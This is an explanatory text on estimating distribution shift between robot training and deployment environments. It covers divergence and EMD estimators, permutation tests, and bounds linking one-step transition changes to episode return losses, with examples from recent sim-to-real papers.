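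Now suppose that the corridor stays as it was in training, but the second program commands "forward" nine times in ten. The outcome part is zero and the input part is 0.511 nats. The joint KL is more than four times as large as under Change A, although the environment has not changed. A joint comparison therefore mixes changes in the environment with changes in behaviour. To measure the environment alone, the engineer has to compare next states within matched state-action pairs, as the dynamics gap does. (The dynamics gap weights the pairs by how often they occur in Q, and the chain rule above weights them by P, so the two averages can differ.)

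JS splits in the same way, as *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) and *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) show. The input part is the information a line's input gives about which log the line came from, and the outcome part is the information the outcome adds once the input is known. Oda also proves that if the inputs have the same distribution in both logs and each input has only one possible outcome within each log, the outcome part divided by ln 2 is the share of inputs whose outcome differs between the logs.

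A measure that compares the wrong distributions can rank shifts in the wrong order. Oda tested ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets and scored each by how often it gave a larger value to a pair with a changed relation between input and outcome than to a pair with changed inputs only. Two measures that compared only inputs got the order wrong every time, for a score of 0, while the two that estimated the outcome part of the shift scored 1.

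Methods that train a predictor on one dataset and test it on the other scored about 0.8. Their weakness is that a predictor also makes errors on unfamiliar inputs, even where the relation between inputs and outputs has not changed. In one of Oda's tests, such a score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 only because the inputs moved apart. An engineer runs the same risk by fitting a model to the training log and using its prediction error on the new log as the size of the shift.

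### State-action pairs without a match

The corridor robot starts 9 cells from the goal and never moves farther away in training as long as it commands "forward". Under Change B, a throw can leave it 12 cells away, and the training log has no lines for that distance. The outcome part has no definite value for such inputs. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out this problem for conditional shifts in general.

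An estimate can mislead because it treats the missing comparison as a difference of zero. Oda shows that the outcome part of JS can be at most ln 2 minus the input part. If the input alone is always enough to tell which log a line came from, the outcome part is zero however much the environment has changed. Oda therefore advises against concluding anything from a small outcome part when the input part is large.

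If the training environment is a simulator, the best remedy is to start it in the missing states, apply the missing actions and record what happens. Otherwise, the engineer can pool states that should behave alike, such as the cells of the corridor, after checking this assumption on the states that both logs cover. *General and Estimable Learning Bound* instead uses optimal transport to pair the inputs in one dataset with similar inputs in the other. The result includes any difference between the paired inputs themselves. Applying the same pairing to two training logs shows how large that contribution is.

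If some lines have no match, the average shift should be reported as a range. For example, if 20 per cent of the lines in the changed log have no match and the average total variation over the others is 0.1, the average over all lines lies between 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28, because total variation is between 0 and 1 for each pair. KL has no upper limit, so its range would have no upper end.

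### Histograms and smoothing

For a small number of possible outcomes, the simplest estimate replaces each probability with the share of lines that have that outcome. This works for JS and total variation. For KL it has an infinite bias, as *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) notes, because by chance the log for the second distribution may lack an outcome that the other log contains. The usual remedy is to add a small constant γ to every count. With K possible outcomes, n lines and nᵢ lines with outcome i, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives the smoothed probability as

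(nᵢ + γ) / (n + Kγ).

Suppose a training log has 100 "forward" commands, of which 90 produced forward movement, 10 produced no movement and none produced a throw. In a log recorded after Change B, the counts are 60, 10 and 30. The table gives the estimate of KL(Q‖P) when the engineer smooths only the training log. The last row uses a training log ten times as long, with the same proportions.

| Commands in the training log | γ | Estimated KL(Q‖P), nats |
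|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.47 |

The true value is infinite, so none of these estimates is close. When γ is small, dividing it by 10 adds about 0.3 × ln 10 = 0.69 nats, because 30 per cent of the new movements fall in the empty bin. Two teams with identical robots could publish 0.79 and 2.16 for the same change only because they chose different values of γ. Recording more training data also raises the estimate, so a KL value based on smoothed counts can't be interpreted without γ and the lengths of the logs.

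*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) states that every estimator of KL has infinite worst-case error, whatever the sample sizes, unless one assumes a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities. With such a limit, the amount of data needed from the distribution in the denominator grows in proportion to the limit. JS needs no smoothing here, and the counts for Change B give the correct value of 0.119 with either length of training log.

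Continuous quantities first have to be divided into bins. Six features with ten bins each give a million combined bins, and nearly all of them are empty in any practical log.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimates avoid bins by using the distance between recorded points as an indication of density. For each of the n points in the log from P, let ρ be the distance to the nearest other point in the same log, and ν the distance to the nearest of the m points in the log from Q. In d dimensions, the density near the point is roughly proportional to 1/(nρᵈ) in P and to 1/(mνᵈ) in Q. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over all the points, gives

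KL(P‖Q) ≈ average of d · ln(ν/ρ) + ln( m/(n − 1) ).

For large logs of equal length with three features, the estimated ratio is 2³ = 8 at a point whose nearest point from Q is twice as far away as its nearest point from P. That point contributes ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The formula fails when values repeat, because ρ is then zero, so it doesn't suit movements counted in whole cells.

The factor d also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in ν/ρ when there are many features. With 200 features, a 1 per cent error in ν/ρ changes a point's contribution by 2 nats. In high dimensions a point's neighbours tend to lie at nearly the same distance from it, so the estimate may reflect little other than these errors.

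Oda tested how much this matters, using a nearest-neighbour estimate of the outcome part of JS and 6,000 examples per dataset. Only two features carried information about the change, and the rest were noise. The estimate separated changed relations from changed inputs perfectly with up to 32 features, scored 0.72 with 64, and did no better than guessing with 256. Doubling the data to 12,000 examples did not make it reliable beyond 64 features. A classifier-based method still worked with 128 features, and with a better classifier it worked with 256. The method is Oda's own and the irrelevant features were artificial, so the exact limits may not carry over to robot data.

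### Classifiers

Suppose an engineer mixes equal numbers of lines from the two logs and trains a classifier to tell which log each line came from. For a line x, the classifier gives the probability c(x) that it came from P. The usual penalty for wrong probabilities is the cross-entropy,

−½ · (average of ln c(x) under P) − ½ · (average of ln(1 − c(x)) under Q).

The best possible classifier gives c(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which is P(x)/(2M(x)), where M is the equal mixture. Its logarithm is ln(P(x)/M(x)) − ln 2. In the same way, ln(1 − c(x)) is ln(Q(x)/M(x)) − ln 2. Substituting both gives

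lowest cross-entropy = ln 2 − ½ KL(P‖M) − ½ KL(Q‖M) = ln 2 − JS.

JS is ln 2 minus the lowest cross-entropy a classifier can achieve. Under Change A, the best classifier gives P a probability of 0.6 after a movement forward and 0.2 otherwise. Its cross-entropy is 0.630, and ln 2 − 0.630 gives the same 0.063 as the definition. Classification accuracy gives total variation instead. Zhang and colleagues present the relation between them, and for an unrestricted classifier it is total variation = 2 × best accuracy − 1. The best accuracy for Change A is 65 per cent, so the total variation is 0.3.

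The engineer has to calculate the cross-entropy on lines left out of the classifier's training, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training lines and make two identical environments look entirely different. On new lines, an imperfect classifier has a higher cross-entropy on average than the best possible one, so the method tends to underestimate JS.

Oda estimates the outcome part by training one classifier on the inputs alone and another on inputs and outcomes together, then subtracting the joint classifier's cross-entropy from the input classifier's. A poor input classifier can make the estimate too high, and a poor joint classifier can make it too low, in each case by as much as that classifier's excess cross-entropy. An engineer should therefore try to improve the input classifier before raising an alarm, and the joint classifier before declaring two environments alike. Oda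 also found that a widely used library automatically stops training early on datasets above 10,000 examples, which kept the joint classifier from picking up the weak signal it needed.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use two classifiers to estimate the odds that an agent's recorded transition came from Q rather than P. One uses the state and action, and the other also uses the next state. The second classifier's log odds minus the first's equal the log ratio of the transition probabilities, ln[ Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ].

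For example, suppose the log recorded after Change A has twice as many "forward" commands as the training log. The odds that a line with the command "forward" came from Q are then 2 to 1. If the line also shows that the robot moved one cell forward, the odds are 2 × 0.6 to 0.9, or 1.33 to 1. The difference of the logarithms is ln 1.33 − ln 2 = −0.405, which equals ln(0.6/0.9), so the unequal number of commands has no effect. Averaging this difference over all the lines of the log recorded after the change gives KL(Q‖P) for the transitions.

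Eysenbach and colleagues used the ratio to adjust rewards in the training environment so that a policy learned there would suit the changed one. *DARA* (2022) learns the same ratio from two fixed datasets. Eysenbach's method assumes that every transition possible in the changed environment is also possible in training. Change B violates this assumption, so the log ratio for a throw backward is infinite. Software commonly limits a classifier's probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, and the choice of range then affects KL as arbitrarily as the choice of γ does in a histogram.

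### Exact and regularised transport

EMD needs no estimate of the probabilities. If both logs have n lines, each line has a weight of 1/n, and EMD is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each line in one log with a different line in the other. With a single feature, sorting both logs and matching them in order gives the best pairing. If three training movements were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres and three later ones were 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 metres, the sorted pairs differ by 0.2, 0 and 0.1 metres, so EMD is 0.1 metres. With more features, sorting no longer guarantees the best pairing, and the computing time of exact methods grows roughly with the cube of n.

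Entropy-regularised transport is faster. It minimises

Σ f(x, y) · d(x, y) − ε · (entropy of f),

where f(x, y) is again the amount moved from x to y. The added term favours plans that spread each amount over many destinations. To solve the problem, the computer starts with a table of the values e^(−d(x, y)/ε), rescales its rows to match P and its columns to match Q, and repeats both steps until the table hardly changes.

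The spreading introduces an error. Suppose P and Q are identical, with probability 0.5 on each of two neighbouring cells, so the true EMD is 0. With ε = 0.5, the regularised plan still moves 12 per cent of the probability from one cell to the other, which gives an estimate of 0.12 cells. With ε = 0.1 the estimate is about 0.00005 cells, but a smaller ε generally requires more repetitions. A common correction takes the regularised EMD between P and Q and subtracts the average of the regularised EMDs from P to itself and from Q to itself, so identical distributions give zero. As with γ, papers should report the ε they used alongside the result.

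### How dimension affects EMD estimates

The other difficulty is the amount of data needed, which a faster computer doesn't reduce. Suppose the data have d features and are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Balls of radius r around n recorded points fill a volume of at most a constant times n · rᵈ. If r is a small enough multiple of n^(−1/d), the balls cover less than half of the cube, so most of the probability has to be moved farther than r to reach a recorded point. The EMD between the true distribution and the sample therefore cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d) as n grows.

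With d features, for d of three or more, the expected error falls as n^(−1/d). With one feature, it falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With ten features, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much. The rate depends on the dimension of the region that the data occupy, which may be much smaller than the number of sensors if their readings are closely related.

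### Averages of one-dimensional distances

Robots can seldom provide a thousand times as much data. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid this problem by calculating EMD separately for each feature. They compared the joint positions, joint velocities and policy actions of a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, with those from either a modified simulator or the real machine. They rescaled each feature by its range in the target data, calculated an EMD for each joint's position, velocity and action, averaged each of the three over the joints, and added the averages. Each EMD calculation needs only sorting, and its error falls at the one-dimensional rate.

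They used the result to correct a simulator by searching for settings that made its movements resemble the target data. In one test they chose six values for friction and armature (a form of rotational inertia) in the joints of a simulated target robot, then tried to recover them from its movements. With perfect data, all the methods they compared came close, although their own overestimated the friction of one joint type by 16 per cent. They then added random disturbances to the motors and shifted the recordings in time by up to a tenth of a second. At the highest noise level, the average error was 19 per cent for their method, 86 per cent for a moment-by-moment comparison of the same sensor readings, and 38 per cent for a moment-by-moment comparison that also used the position and velocity of the robot's body. The shift in time favours any method that ignores the order of events, but real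 recordings do have such delays.

The method also worked on hardware. With a spring tied to one leg, the robot drifted more than two metres in a four-second test under the original policy. Dao and Fern recorded 64 four-second runs, used them to correct the simulator, and trained the policy further in it. This reduced the worst drift to about 0.4 metres. They had no motion-capture system to collect the data the rival methods need, so the hardware experiment doesn't show that their method is better.

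Averaging over features misses any change in how the features vary together. Suppose each of a robot's two wheels turns at speed 1 half the time and at speed 2 the other half. In training, both wheels always turn at the same speed and the robot drives straight. After a fault, they always turn at different speeds and the robot swerves. Each wheel's distribution of speeds is unchanged, so the average of the one-dimensional distances is 0, but the EMD for the two wheels together is 1.

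*Deep into The Domain Shift* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with KL. The example starts with two independent standard normal features. Moving the mean of one feature by 1 gives a KL of 0.5, and so does leaving both means alone and introducing a correlation of about 0.8. The average of the one-dimensional EMDs is 0.5 for the moved mean and 0 for the correlation.

Dao and Fern ignored correlations between joints because, they argue, these depend mostly on the robot's build, its controller and its contact with the ground, and only weakly on the simulator settings they were adjusting. This is reasonable for tuning a known simulator, but a forecaster who doesn't know what has changed can't rely on it. A simple safeguard is to add combinations of features to the list. For example, the difference between the two wheel speeds is always 0 in training and always 1 or −1 after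 the fault, so a one-dimensional distance for this difference reveals the change.

### The noise floor

Estimates of these measures are rarely zero, even when nothing has changed. If two samples of 100 "forward" moves come from the same training corridor, their EMD is the absolute difference between their success rates. The signed difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.042. The size of a normally distributed error averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the EMD averages about 0.034 cells, which is the noise floor for samples of this size.

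Under Change A, the EMD of 0.3 is far above the floor. If the success rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.88, the true EMD would be 0.02, and 100 moves would be too few to distinguish it from no change. The floor falls to 0.017 with 400 moves in each sample and to 0.0034 with 10,000. Subtracting the floor from every estimate would be wrong, because under Change A sampling errors raise the estimate as often as they lower it, so it already averages 0.3.

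Histogram estimates of KL and JS have a noise floor too, and it rises with the number of bins. When nothing has changed, KL averages about (K − 1)/n for K well-filled bins and n lines in each log, and JS averages about a quarter of that. For KL, this gives 0.01 nats for two samples of 100 moves with two outcomes, and about 0.05 nats for two logs of 1,000 lines with 50 bins. Anyone comparing two published shifts should therefore check that the logs had similar lengths and the same bins.

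### Permutation tests and same-environment controls

A permutation test estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. The engineer calculates the distance between the two logs, then pools all the records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the distance between those groups. The engineer repeats the random split thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of splits whose distance is at least as large as the observed one.

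For example, if 90 of 100 moves succeeded in the first log and 80 of 100 in the second, EMD is 0.10, about three times the noise floor. But about 7 per cent of random shuffles give a distance at least that large, so the evidence for a change is only moderate. A small shift can also give a small p-value if the logs are large. With a million moves in each log, a fall in the success rate from 0.900 to 0.898 would be very strong evidence of a change, but it would hardly affect the robot.

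The test is valid only if the shuffled records are independent. Successive lines in a log usually aren't, because a robot's position at one moment largely determines its position at the next, so shuffling single lines makes the noise floor look much lower than it is. Shuffling whole episodes or trials instead fixes this.

In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in an experiment with live guppies. They trained a robotic fish in simulation to lead another fish back and forth between two goals, training one policy with each of four models of guppy behavior. They ran each policy in 18 trials of 15 minutes with real guppies and in 18 simulated trials, and calculated the EMD between the real and simulated distributions of goals reached. The averages in the table come from the totals they give.

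| Model of the guppy | Average goals, simulation | Average goals, live fish | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Reacts according to zones of distance | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Reacts to social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network trained on recordings | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

With 100,000 shuffles of whole trials, the p-value was below 0.01 for all four policies. For the first three models, EMD is almost the same as the difference between the averages, so it adds little. For the neural network, the averages differ by only 1.1 goals but EMD is 7.8. Most of that distance comes from the difference in spread, because the live fish differed from one another far more than the simulated ones did. These distances compare the results of whole trials rather than single transitions, so they are closer to a performance gap than to a dynamics gap.

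Hocke and colleagues also compared quantities recorded 25 times a second, such as the distance between robot and fish. Each set of 18 trials contains about 400,000 such records, but only the trials are independent of each other. They therefore calculated an EMD for every pairing of a simulated trial with a live one and took the median of the 324 results. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole trials at random and recalculated the median.

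A permutation test cannot show whether a difference is larger than the environment's normal variation. If an engineer records one log on Monday and the other on Friday, a fuller battery or a warmer room may produce a small p-value even though nothing worth forecasting has changed. A same-environment control measures that variation by comparing two logs from the training environment, recorded as far apart in time and circumstances as the logs in the real comparison.

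Hocke and colleagues ran a control of this kind in simulation. The EMD was at most 1.22 goals when they tested a policy with the fish model it had trained with, and between 7.90 and 47.54 when they tested it with one of the other models. This is good evidence that the differences between the models are real. The control is less suitable for judging the distance of 7.8 between the neural network and live guppies, because it used 50 simulated episodes per combination, and simulated fish vary much less than live ones. A matching control would need two separate sets of live trials with the same policy. Splitting the existing 18 trials into two groups of nine would give a rough figure that is too high, because the noise floor for groups of nine is about 1.4 times the floor for groups of 18.

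## From a difference in one step to a loss over a whole episode

KL, JS and EMD compare next-state distributions for a single step, but the performance drop is measured over a whole episode. The two are easy to connect in the corridor. Under Change A, each "forward" command moves the robot 0.3 cells less, on average, than in training. The robot took an average of 1.11 steps per cell in training, so each command sets it back 0.33 steps. It needs 15 commands on average to reach the goal after the change, so the performance drop is 15 × 0.33, or about 5 steps. A similar sum works for any policy and any change of transitions, as long as it counts the right states and uses the right values.

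### The return-gap identity

Suppose that rewards are the same in both environments, and let V be the policy's value function in training. When the agent takes action a in state s, the change lowers the expected value of the next state by

δ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − Σₛ′ Q(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

To add up these losses, imagine a run whose first n transitions follow the changed environment and whose later transitions follow the training environment. Call its expected return Jₙ. Then J₀ is J(π; P), and Jₙ approaches J(π; Q) as n grows, because discounting makes the remaining steps negligible. The runs behind Jₙ and Jₙ₊₁ are alike except for one transition, which follows P in the first and Q in the second. Both then continue in training, where V gives the worth of the state they have reached. The difference is therefore

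Jₙ − Jₙ₊₁ = γⁿ⁺¹ · (average of δ over the states and actions that π meets at step n in Q).

Adding these differences for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the return-gap identity:

J(π; P) − J(π; Q) = γ/(1 − γ) · (average of δ over the state-action pairs that π visits in Q).

The average weights step n in proportion to γⁿ. The factor in front of it is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 19 when γ is 0.95. Without discounting, the factor is the expected number of steps in the episode, which is 15 in the corridor calculation.

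Jamieson presents the same identity in matrix form in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning. Exchanging P and Q gives a second version, which averages over the pairs that the policy visits in training but uses the policy's values in the changed environment. An engineer with only training data can't calculate either version, because the first needs the states visited after the change and the second needs the policy's values after it.

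### Bounds from total variation and EMD

A bound replaces the missing information with a worst case. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, so that V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), and let ε be the largest total variation between P(· | s, a) and Q(· | s, a) for any state and action. Then δ is at most ε times the range of V, and the identity gives

|J(π; P) − J(π; Q)| ≤ γRε/(1 − γ)².

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). The paper uses it to work out how far an agent can trust a model built from limited experience.

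If V instead changes by at most L per unit of ground distance, then δ is at most L times the EMD. With Δ for the largest EMD at any state and action, the second bound is

|J(π; P) − J(π; Q)| ≤ γLΔ/(1 − γ).

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved a bound of this type for environments in which nearby states lead to nearby next states. A function is Lipschitz if its steepness never exceeds some fixed number, and L is that number for the value function.

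We can try both bounds on Change A with γ = 0.95 and 1 added to every reward, including the rewards of 0 that follow arrival. The robot then earns 0 per step on the way to the goal and 1 per step once there. This raises every return by 20 but does not change the gap between environments. With ε = 0.3 and R = 1, the simulation lemma allows a gap of 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 114. No return can exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.053, which means the change may affect little more than one command in twenty.

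Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the way the usual proof accumulates errors. It lets another 0.3 of the probability go astray at every step, so after five steps it has counted 1.5, more than all the probability there is. In fact at least 0.7 of whatever the two runs still have in common survives each step. After five steps they share at least 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. With this correction and R = 1, the bound becomes

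1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is 17.0 for Change A. Lobel and Parr also proved that total variation alone can't give a better one. In their worst case, an agent collects a reward of 1 for ever in training, while after the change it has a chance ε at each step of falling into a state that never pays anything again.

Change A only delays the robot, reducing the exact return from 12.0 in training to 9.4 afterwards. The EMD bound is closer to this loss because it uses the actual slope of the value function, which is at most 1.1 per cell here.

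| Calculation for Change A | Largest drop allowed |
|---|---|
| Total variation, simulation lemma | 114 |
| Total variation, bound of Lobel and Parr | 17.0 |
| EMD, largest value at any state and action | 6.3 |
| EMD, averaged over the pairs visited after the change | 3.3 |
| Exact drop | 2.6 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a sign that better guarantees must come from training simulators differently, since sharper analysis can improve them only slightly. That is true for someone who knows only ε, but the table shows how much an engineer can still gain by learning the slope of the value function and which states the policy visits.

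Changes in reward add less to these bounds than changes in transitions. If each expected reward can differ by 0.01, the return can differ by 0.01/(1 − γ) = 0.2, whereas a total variation of 0.01 in the transitions allows a difference of 3.8 by the simulation lemma. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the transition term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. A wrong reward affects the return only once, but a wrong transition can leave the agent in a worse position for the rest of the episode.

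The same bounds also limit regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Lobel and Parr show that when the best policy for one environment is run in the other, its regret is at most twice the bound on how much a single policy's total reward can differ between the two. For Change A this gives a limit of 34, which is more than the largest possible regret of 20. The true regret is zero because "forward" remains the best command.

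### Crossing times in the corridor

If the robot always commands "forward", its expected crossing time can be calculated exactly. On average, the distance covered is the mean speed times the number of steps, and the robot can't overshoot the goal because it advances at most one cell per step. The expected crossing time is therefore 9 divided by the mean speed, as long as the mean speed is positive. The times in the table are for a corridor that extends endlessly behind the starting point, and steps are again counted without discounting.

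| Environment | Total variation | EMD, cells | Mean speed, cells per step | Expected steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Change A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Change B, k = 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Change B, k = 5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.9 | infinite |

With k = 5 the robot drifts backwards. It reaches the goal in about 4.5 per cent of episodes, through a lucky series of early movements, and never arrives in the others. With k = 2 the mean speed is zero, and the robot eventually reaches the goal, but the expected number of steps is still infinite.

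Total variation is the same for Change A and every version of Change B, so it doesn't separate a five-step delay from complete failure. EMD ranks all four rows correctly. It equals the lost speed, so the crossing time is 9/(0.9 − EMD). But the loss isn't proportional to EMD. Doubling EMD from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the loss from 5 steps to 20, and an EMD of 0.8 would raise it to 80.

This agreement depends on several features of the example. One is that all the probability that moves goes in the same direction, away from the goal. If "forward" instead moved the robot two cells with probability 0.45 and otherwise left it in place, half of the displaced probability would go forwards and half backwards. EMD would be 0.9, larger than under Change B with k = 1, but the mean speed would still be 0.9 cells per step. The robot would need five successful jumps to reach or pass the goal, which would take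 11.1 steps on average.

The value of a cell also rises at the same rate all along the corridor, so it doesn't matter where the lost movement occurs. The change is the same in every cell, and the robot uses only the altered command. Finally, the changes in the table are all harmful, but EMD has no sign, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a deterioration. If the success rate of "forward" rose from 0.9 to 1, EMD would be 0.1 even though the crossing time would fall to 9 steps.

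### Errors that grow and errors that die out

Suppose a change pushes three objects 1 centimetre further off course at every step. The first is a robot that follows a painted line and halves its sideways error each time it steers. The second is a robot that drives without checking its position, so each new error adds to the old ones. The third is a ball near the top of a hill, whose distance from its intended path doubles with each step. After ten steps the errors are 2 centimetres, 10 centimetres and 10.2 metres, although the one-step EMD is 1 centimetre in all three cases.

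Asadi and colleagues describe this with a constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If the EMD of a single step is at most Δ, the EMD after n steps is at most

Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

K can be the smaller of the two environments' constants. The three examples have K = 0.5, 1 and 2. The errors can reach this limit when movements are deterministic and linear, so no general formula can give a lower one.

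Adding up the differences at each step gives a bound on the difference in value. If rewards change by at most K_R per unit of distance and γK is below 1, the difference in value is at most γK_RΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)). With γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γK) is 1.9 for K = 0.5, 20 for K = 1 and 83 for K = 1.04, so a small error in estimating K changes the bound a great deal when γK is close to 1. In the corridor, K and K_R are both 1, and the bound for Change A is 114, no better than the simulation lemma. The bound is this large because it allows for a value function with a slope of 20 per cell, although the real slope is 1.1.

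Ordinary obstacles can push K above the limit. Asadi and colleagues give a small grid world in which K is 2. If two agents stand side by side and both try to move up, one may succeed while a wall stops the other, which increases the distance between them from one cell to two. This happens only at obstacles, but it sets K for the whole grid because K is the worst case over all states. With K at 2, the value bound would require a discount factor below 0.5.

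The n-step bound also assumes a fixed sequence of actions, so it leaves out any correction by the policy. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a growth constant for the policy and the model together. This suits the line-following robot, because its errors shrink only as long as it keeps steering. If the same change also covered the line with dust, the robot could no longer correct its errors, and they would accumulate. A forecaster who assumes that errors will shrink has to check that the policy can still observe and correct them.

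### The states that the policy visits

The average in the return-gap identity covers only the state-action pairs that one policy visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a model's largest error at any state and action with its average error over data that a particular policy collected. The average is much easier to estimate, but it gives little information about the model's error under a policy that visits other pairs.

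Suppose a warehouse robot always uses aisle 1 and the floor of aisle 3 becomes slippery. A log of the robot's journeys shows no change, which is correct for predicting the performance drop, because the old policy never reaches the slippery floor. But the log is misleading about adaptation, because a robot that starts to explore, or finds aisle 1 blocked, will soon reach that floor. An improvement can also be missing from the log. If a new door opens a short cut through aisle 3, the old policy earns the same reward as before, and its log doesn't show that a better policy now exists.

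A log of the old policy from before the change is an even weaker guide, because change B throws the robot to cells it never visited in training. The identity gives those cells a large weight when throws are frequent. The most direct way to estimate the drop is to run the old policy after the change, but then the engineer can measure the return itself. Comparing transitions is then mainly useful for finding where the loss arises.

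The average can also hide a change at the one state that determines the outcome. Suppose an undiscounted delivery takes 1,000 movements of one metre, one of which crosses a ramp. After a change, the robot falls off the ramp half the time, landing a metre from where it should be, and the delivery fails. The other movements are unchanged, so the average EMD is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 metres. A different change shortens every movement by 1 centimetre, which gives an average EMD of 0.01 metres, twenty times as large. The first change makes half the deliveries fail, while the second adds about ten movements to each. A log of 1,000 movements contains the ramp only once, so even a careful test would probably miss the first change.

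In *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*, Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020) use an average over visited states more helpfully. For each old action, they let the agent pick the action in the changed environment that best reproduces the old result, and they assume that the remaining total variation is small. Under Change C it is zero because "back" now does what "forward" did, whereas comparing each command with itself gives 0.9. Under Change A the best replacement for "forward" is still "forward", so 0.3 remains.

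For a policy that the method learns, the total variation distance between whole trajectories before and after the change is at most on the order of the number of steps times the average remaining mismatch, plus a learning error that shrinks with practice. The average runs over the states that the new policy visits in the changed environment, so a mismatch in a distant part of the building counts only if the adapted robot goes there. Nobody knows which states the robot will visit until it has adapted.

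One can also compare the distributions of state-action pairs visited in the two environments, rather than single transitions. The return is the average reward over the visited pairs divided by 1 − γ, so *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* bounds the return gap by the slope of the reward times the EMD between the two distributions, divided by 1 − γ. This distance already includes any growth or correction of errors because it is computed from complete runs. However, it requires runs in both environments, and the bound holds only for the policy used in those runs.

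### Changes that leave value alone, and values with cliffs

When a shift only moves probability between states of equal value, δ is zero, but KL, JS and EMD can all be large. This can happen, for example, when every wall in the environment of a robot that uses a camera is repainted.

If the old value function is available, an engineer can avoid this problem by calculating δ directly from recorded transitions. However, a neural network's values are least reliable in states that were rare in training, and a change in the environment often leads to such states. The values also belong to the old policy, so δ is a poor guide to the reward a new policy could earn. EMD is a more cautious choice because, by its dual form, it is the largest difference that any value function with a slope of at most 1 could produce. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement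 Learning* (2018) uses this dual form to connect the two approaches.

Where value drops suddenly, as at the stairwell, EMD gives only a weak guarantee, and the robot's route matters a great deal. For example, suppose a robot makes 100 movements along the edge of a cliff, and after a change each movement has a 1 per cent chance of ending one cell closer to the edge than intended. The one-step EMD is 0.01 cells and the total variation is 0.01, whichever row the robot walks in. If it walks in the row next to the drop, it falls in 63 per cent of journeys. If it walks one row further in and steers back after every slip, it falls only when it slips twice in a row, which happens in about 1 per cent of journeys.

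On a grid, the cliff makes L large but finite. If position is continuous, the value can drop at a single point, which makes L infinite, so the EMD bound gives no information. Legged robots may encounter many such points, because a foot supports the robot if it lands just inside the edge of a step but may not if it lands just outside.

### Wasserstein bounds in work on deployment and simulation

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the EMD bound to the difference between simulation and deployment. All of them assume a limit on the slope of the value function, and none uses a measured EMD between real and simulated transitions to predict a loss.

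*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the second version of the return-gap identity to safety. The agent has a separate count of costs, such as collisions, which has to stay within a budget. The paper's lemma bounds the expected cost in reality by the average cost in simulation plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average EMD between simulated and real transitions. Here L is the slope of the real cost function, and the EMD is averaged over the pairs that the policy visits in simulation. The agent can therefore lower its own bound by staying away from places where the simulator is wrong.

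Neither L nor the EMD is known before deployment, so As and colleagues run each action in a set of simulators with randomly varied physical parameters and measure how much the predicted next states vary. During training, they multiply this variance by a constant and add the result to the cost as a penalty. They prove that the resulting policy is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. Some constant meets this condition if the mismatch is limited, but in practice the engineer has to choose the constant by trial.

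The method kept two kinds of real robot within their safety limits without further training, which ordinary random variation of the simulator often failed to do. In one recorded run of a four-legged robot, the variance rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped. This supports using the variance as a warning sign, but it doesn't test the bound. The simulators' predictions can differ only because of the parameters that the engineer varied. If the simulators differ only in friction and the real floor throws the robot backwards, they may all predict the same wrong result, and the penalty will be small where the danger is greatest.

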